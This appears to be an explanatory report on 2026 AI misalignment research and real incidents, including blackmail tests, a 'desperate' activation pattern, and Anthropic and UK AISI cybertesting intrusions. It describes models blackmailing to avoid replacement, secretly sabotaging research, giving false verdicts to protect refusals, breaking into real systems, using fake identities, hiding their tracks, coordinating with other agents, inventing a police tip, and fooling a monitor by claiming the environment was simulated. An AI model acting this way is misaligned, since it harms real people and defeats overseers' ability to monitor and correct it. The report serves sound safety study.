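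Awareness of being tested affects behaviour in some scenarios, including the blackmail scenario. Lynch and colleagues cite a similar experiment from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), in which suppressing this awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. This is far below the rates reported in the news in 2025, but it means that the zero depended partly on the model recognising the test. Newer models recognise such tests more often. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model made significantly more remarks about tests than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

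### The "desperate" signal

Other Anthropic researchers studied what happens inside a model as it decides to blackmail someone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity for each emotion, such as "desperate", which they could look for as the model processed other text, or strengthen or weaken.

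Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a "desperate" pattern in the model during the blackmail scenario. The pattern first became active as the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. It became active again, and peaked, as the model wrote that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. Across a set of blackmail scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people in 22% of runs. (The 22% for Sonnet 4 above is a different measure.) Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "anger" also raised the rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

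*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, an outside experiment, found much the same in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Steering the model with a pattern that contrasts desperation with calm raised or lowered how often it blackmailed, so the effect is not unique to Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that a model feels anything. They believe the patterns come from pretraining, where predicting what people write requires some grasp of how desperate or frightened people act. That fits the idea that the model fell back on what it had read, but it suggests the source was writing about desperate people rather than stories about evil machines. Removing those stories from the training data would still leave novels, news reports and forum posts in which cornered people do terrible things.

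Anthropic suggests monitoring such patterns in real use as an early warning that a model may be about to misbehave. Monitoring could catch signs that do not always show in the model's text. In a separate test with impossible programming tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning seemed calm.

### What the "story" explanation concedes

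Anthropic's account partly supports the critics' view that the model was only continuing a story. It also weakens the more dramatic reading that the models had a settled will to survive. A model with such a will should not behave much better because its name is Claude, or after training on 3 million tokens of advice about other people's problems.

But these results don't show that real users are safe. A model's only information about its surroundings is the text it receives, and a real company can produce much the same text as the fictional company in the experiments. People have affairs, write about them at work and announce at short notice that an AI system will be replaced. None of these experiments measured how often real work resembles the scenario closely enough to produce the same response.

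The suppression experiments also count against the simplest form of the objection, that models misbehave because they can tell the situation is fake. If that were true of Sonnet 4.5, weakening its sense of fiction should have improved its behavior or made no difference, but in some scenarios it behaved worse. This may not apply to the early 2025 models, which did not have the same training. A model can also continue a story without saying it is in a test.

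### July 2026: four new behaviours

In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published a follow-up to the blackmail study that tested fourteen newer models from six developers. They looked more widely for harmful conduct in simulated workplaces and described four kinds. Models secretly undermined research they objected to, helped a user conceal fraud, gave false verdicts on another model's behaviour, and coached an employee to disclose confidential information. Helping to conceal the fraud is not agentic misalignment in Anthropic's sense, since the user had asked for the help.

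To estimate how often such things happened, they usually ran a fixed scenario 20 times per model. In the research scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly. The figures are rough with so few runs, and a model that scores zero out of 20 could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its runs, more than any other model, but still secretly interfered in 7 of those.

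The false verdicts came mostly from Claude models. The researchers asked each model to judge whether another AI had followed instructions, in cases where that AI had refused on ethical grounds. They added that a truthful "no" would help train future models not to refuse in such cases. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, answered falsely in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The figure fell to 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a false answer would discourage refusals. It was 4.4% when they restored the original consequence but let the model decline to answer.

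Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its recent models never blackmailed anyone in the old test, but that result did not indicate how they would act as judges. The models' apparent motive had also changed, from protecting their own survival to defending conduct they treated as morally right. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether training in ethical reasoning had contributed to this.

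The researchers advise caution with all these rates. As in 2025, they had adjusted the scenarios by testing them on particular models, so low rates for the others may mean little. The cases for the judging test involved objections that Claude models often share, which makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair. For their main examples, the researchers chose runs in which the model did not mention a test, but they could not rule out that it suspected one without saying so.

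Lynch and colleagues wrote that the cases were "not real-world incidents" but that they considered them "early warning signs". Anthropic had presented the blackmail study as an early warning too, but by 2026 Lynch and colleagues could also cite a real case, the attack on the maintainer of matplotlib, a software library.

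## 2026: harmful actions outside simulations and how Anthropic read them

The attack on the matplotlib maintainer became known because the agent published it. Other harmful acts may leave traces only in an agent's logs. Anthropic looks for these partly through offline monitoring, in which an AI model reads records of an agent's work afterwards and flags anything suspicious.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the company's summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This claim is narrow enough that an agent could blackmail an executive and ruin his life without contradicting it.

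The system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave rates for lesser misconduct. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary, monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. Over many millions of responses, rates this low could still mean hundreds of cases.

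Monitor counts also leave out any harmful actions the monitor fails to recognise. When Anthropic later tested a monitor on the record of a real intrusion by Claude Mythos 5, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to judge that nobody could be harmed. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

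### Two cases from ordinary use

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a person behind each contribution. Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. A private individual had deployed the agent to work on real software projects.

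That person later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. They said they had supervised the agent very little, had not told it to attack anyone, and had switched it between models from several companies. If that is true, the agent started the attack on its own, but an operator has a reason to play down their part. The account also doesn't establish which model wrote the post, so the case is not evidence about Claude in particular.

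This case is the most like the blackmail test of any in this section. The agent gathered material about a particular person and used it against him after he made a decision it opposed. But it published the material straight away instead of threatening to, and nobody was about to shut the agent down.

Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cites media reports of another case, in which an agent's user wanted a place in an early-morning class at an Australian gym. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and removed someone else's reservation, which the user had not intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior" because the agent granted the wish in a way the user did not expect.

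### The intrusions disclosed on 30 July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then began searching its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

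All three tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

When Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information at its fictional target, it attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It did this in four runs, copying user data and, in one run, deleting a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

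In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends). Claude had false information about its surroundings, and in its written reasoning, it often described the real internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude believed this. The company was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted.

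By 31 August 2026, Anthropic no longer thought that operational problems alone explained the incidents (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September, it judged the models' actions misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the actions to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

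Experiments on the original records changed Anthropic's mind. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies classified 79% of it as real. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the real internet but hardly ever did so while working towards its goal.

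The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the run after changing what it had just seen. When they strengthened the signs that the environment was real shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. It abandoned its original route every time only when told outright that it had reached the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

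This is strong evidence that what the model wrote about a simulation did not determine its actions. The evidence that it was lying is weaker. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Readings of its internal activity also suggested doubts it had not written down. Anthropic calls those readings inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

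Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission to attack. Extra signs that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of those remaining cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

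The research model's decision to stop was less encouraging than it had seemed in July. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

Anthropic found a training decision that probably contributed to Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found no single cause. It had tried exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version because they seemed to make the model lazy. Employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

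Some coverage did not reflect Anthropic's revised view. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the incidents happened because the environment had accidentally misled the model, "and the model believed it". This is close to the July explanation that Anthropic had just withdrawn.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own case on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a hacking challenge that the institute had run 122 times with seven models. Here too the models had live internet access, but the institute had allowed it deliberately and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

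In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

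One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and materials. In its September assessment, Anthropic had stressed that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the company's own four incidents. The assessment did not cover the institute's test, where both happened.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute thinks the deception was a by-product of trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution. The institute warned that it had seen few events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely such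 behaviour was elsewhere.

Anthropic's first response was mild, saying that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its tone had changed by 23 October, when it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

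The institute's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified its attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

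Anthropic's simulated version showed the opposite pattern to the June 2025 study, where Opus 4 blackmailed people far more often in runs it called real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those it treated either its surroundings or the people it met as fake. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, again only while calling the situation simulated. The models were right that they were in a simulation. These rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary conditions, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

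Even so, a model's belief that it is in a test is a poor reason to dismiss its behaviour. Mythos 5 also said it was in a test when its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says everything is simulated.

### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases. Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of a web-fetching tool. The report covers the company's own use of Claude as well as tests, so it is partly about deployment. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the intrusions. Some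 cases involved American government websites, and the company briefed the White House.

The case that drew the most attention came from a live-internet test of Claude Haiku 4.5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) explains that the model had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page contained no description.

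The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

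Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", by which it means that a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That explanation fits the police tip poorly, because nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5. The model seems to have invented a witness simply because the page had a form for witnesses. Its near-perfect score on the blackmail test did not predict this. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

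### How the cases compare with the blackmail scenario

None of these agents appears to have acted to save itself. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. In the blackmail test, by contrast, the threat of replacement alone led Opus 4 to threaten someone in most runs.

Human instructions also played a larger part than in the blackmail scenario, where nobody asked the model to do anything harmful. In the intrusions and the AISI test, people had told the models to break into something, and the models went after the wrong targets or used unapproved methods. Anthropic therefore believes the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own follow-up tests give some reason to doubt this. In simulated programming work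 with no hacking involved, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its closed test environment in 59% of runs, though Mythos 5.1 never did.

Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three of the July intrusions, and a separate filter in its coding product would have stopped two of them. The filters were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. They don't protect against agents built on other companies' models, and a filter for cyberattacks would probably not catch an insulting blog post or a false witness statement.

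The fourth intrusion, in January 2026, shows that a model can be left without decent alternatives by accident, whereas the blackmail researchers removed them on purpose. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target during an exercise, realised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's system and read someone's personal information. A working exit might have prevented this. When Anthropic gave the research model from the July incidents a way to abandon its task without penalty, the model used it every time if it had only just lost its target.

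The 2026 cases affected real people, but the known harm was limited: one man's reputation was publicly attacked, someone lost a place in a gym class, and an AI model copied, changed or deleted companies' data.

### What it took to find them

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. By the end of the month it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a batch of records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The January intrusion was in those records.

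The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This method relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude, and biased reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

Anthropic had found no signs of misalignment this serious in testing before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, but has since added one. Its monitoring had focused on the company's own agents. For most evaluations, it had automatically reviewed only a sample of records afterwards, and the biggest gap was in evaluations run by outside partners.

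The records in these scans came mostly from tests and training, not from customers, so they cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no agentic misalignment in real deployments. But they show that a case can easily go unnoticed even when the developer has the full record of what its model did.

METR's investigation may provide a more independent view. The agreement Anthropic announced in September runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.
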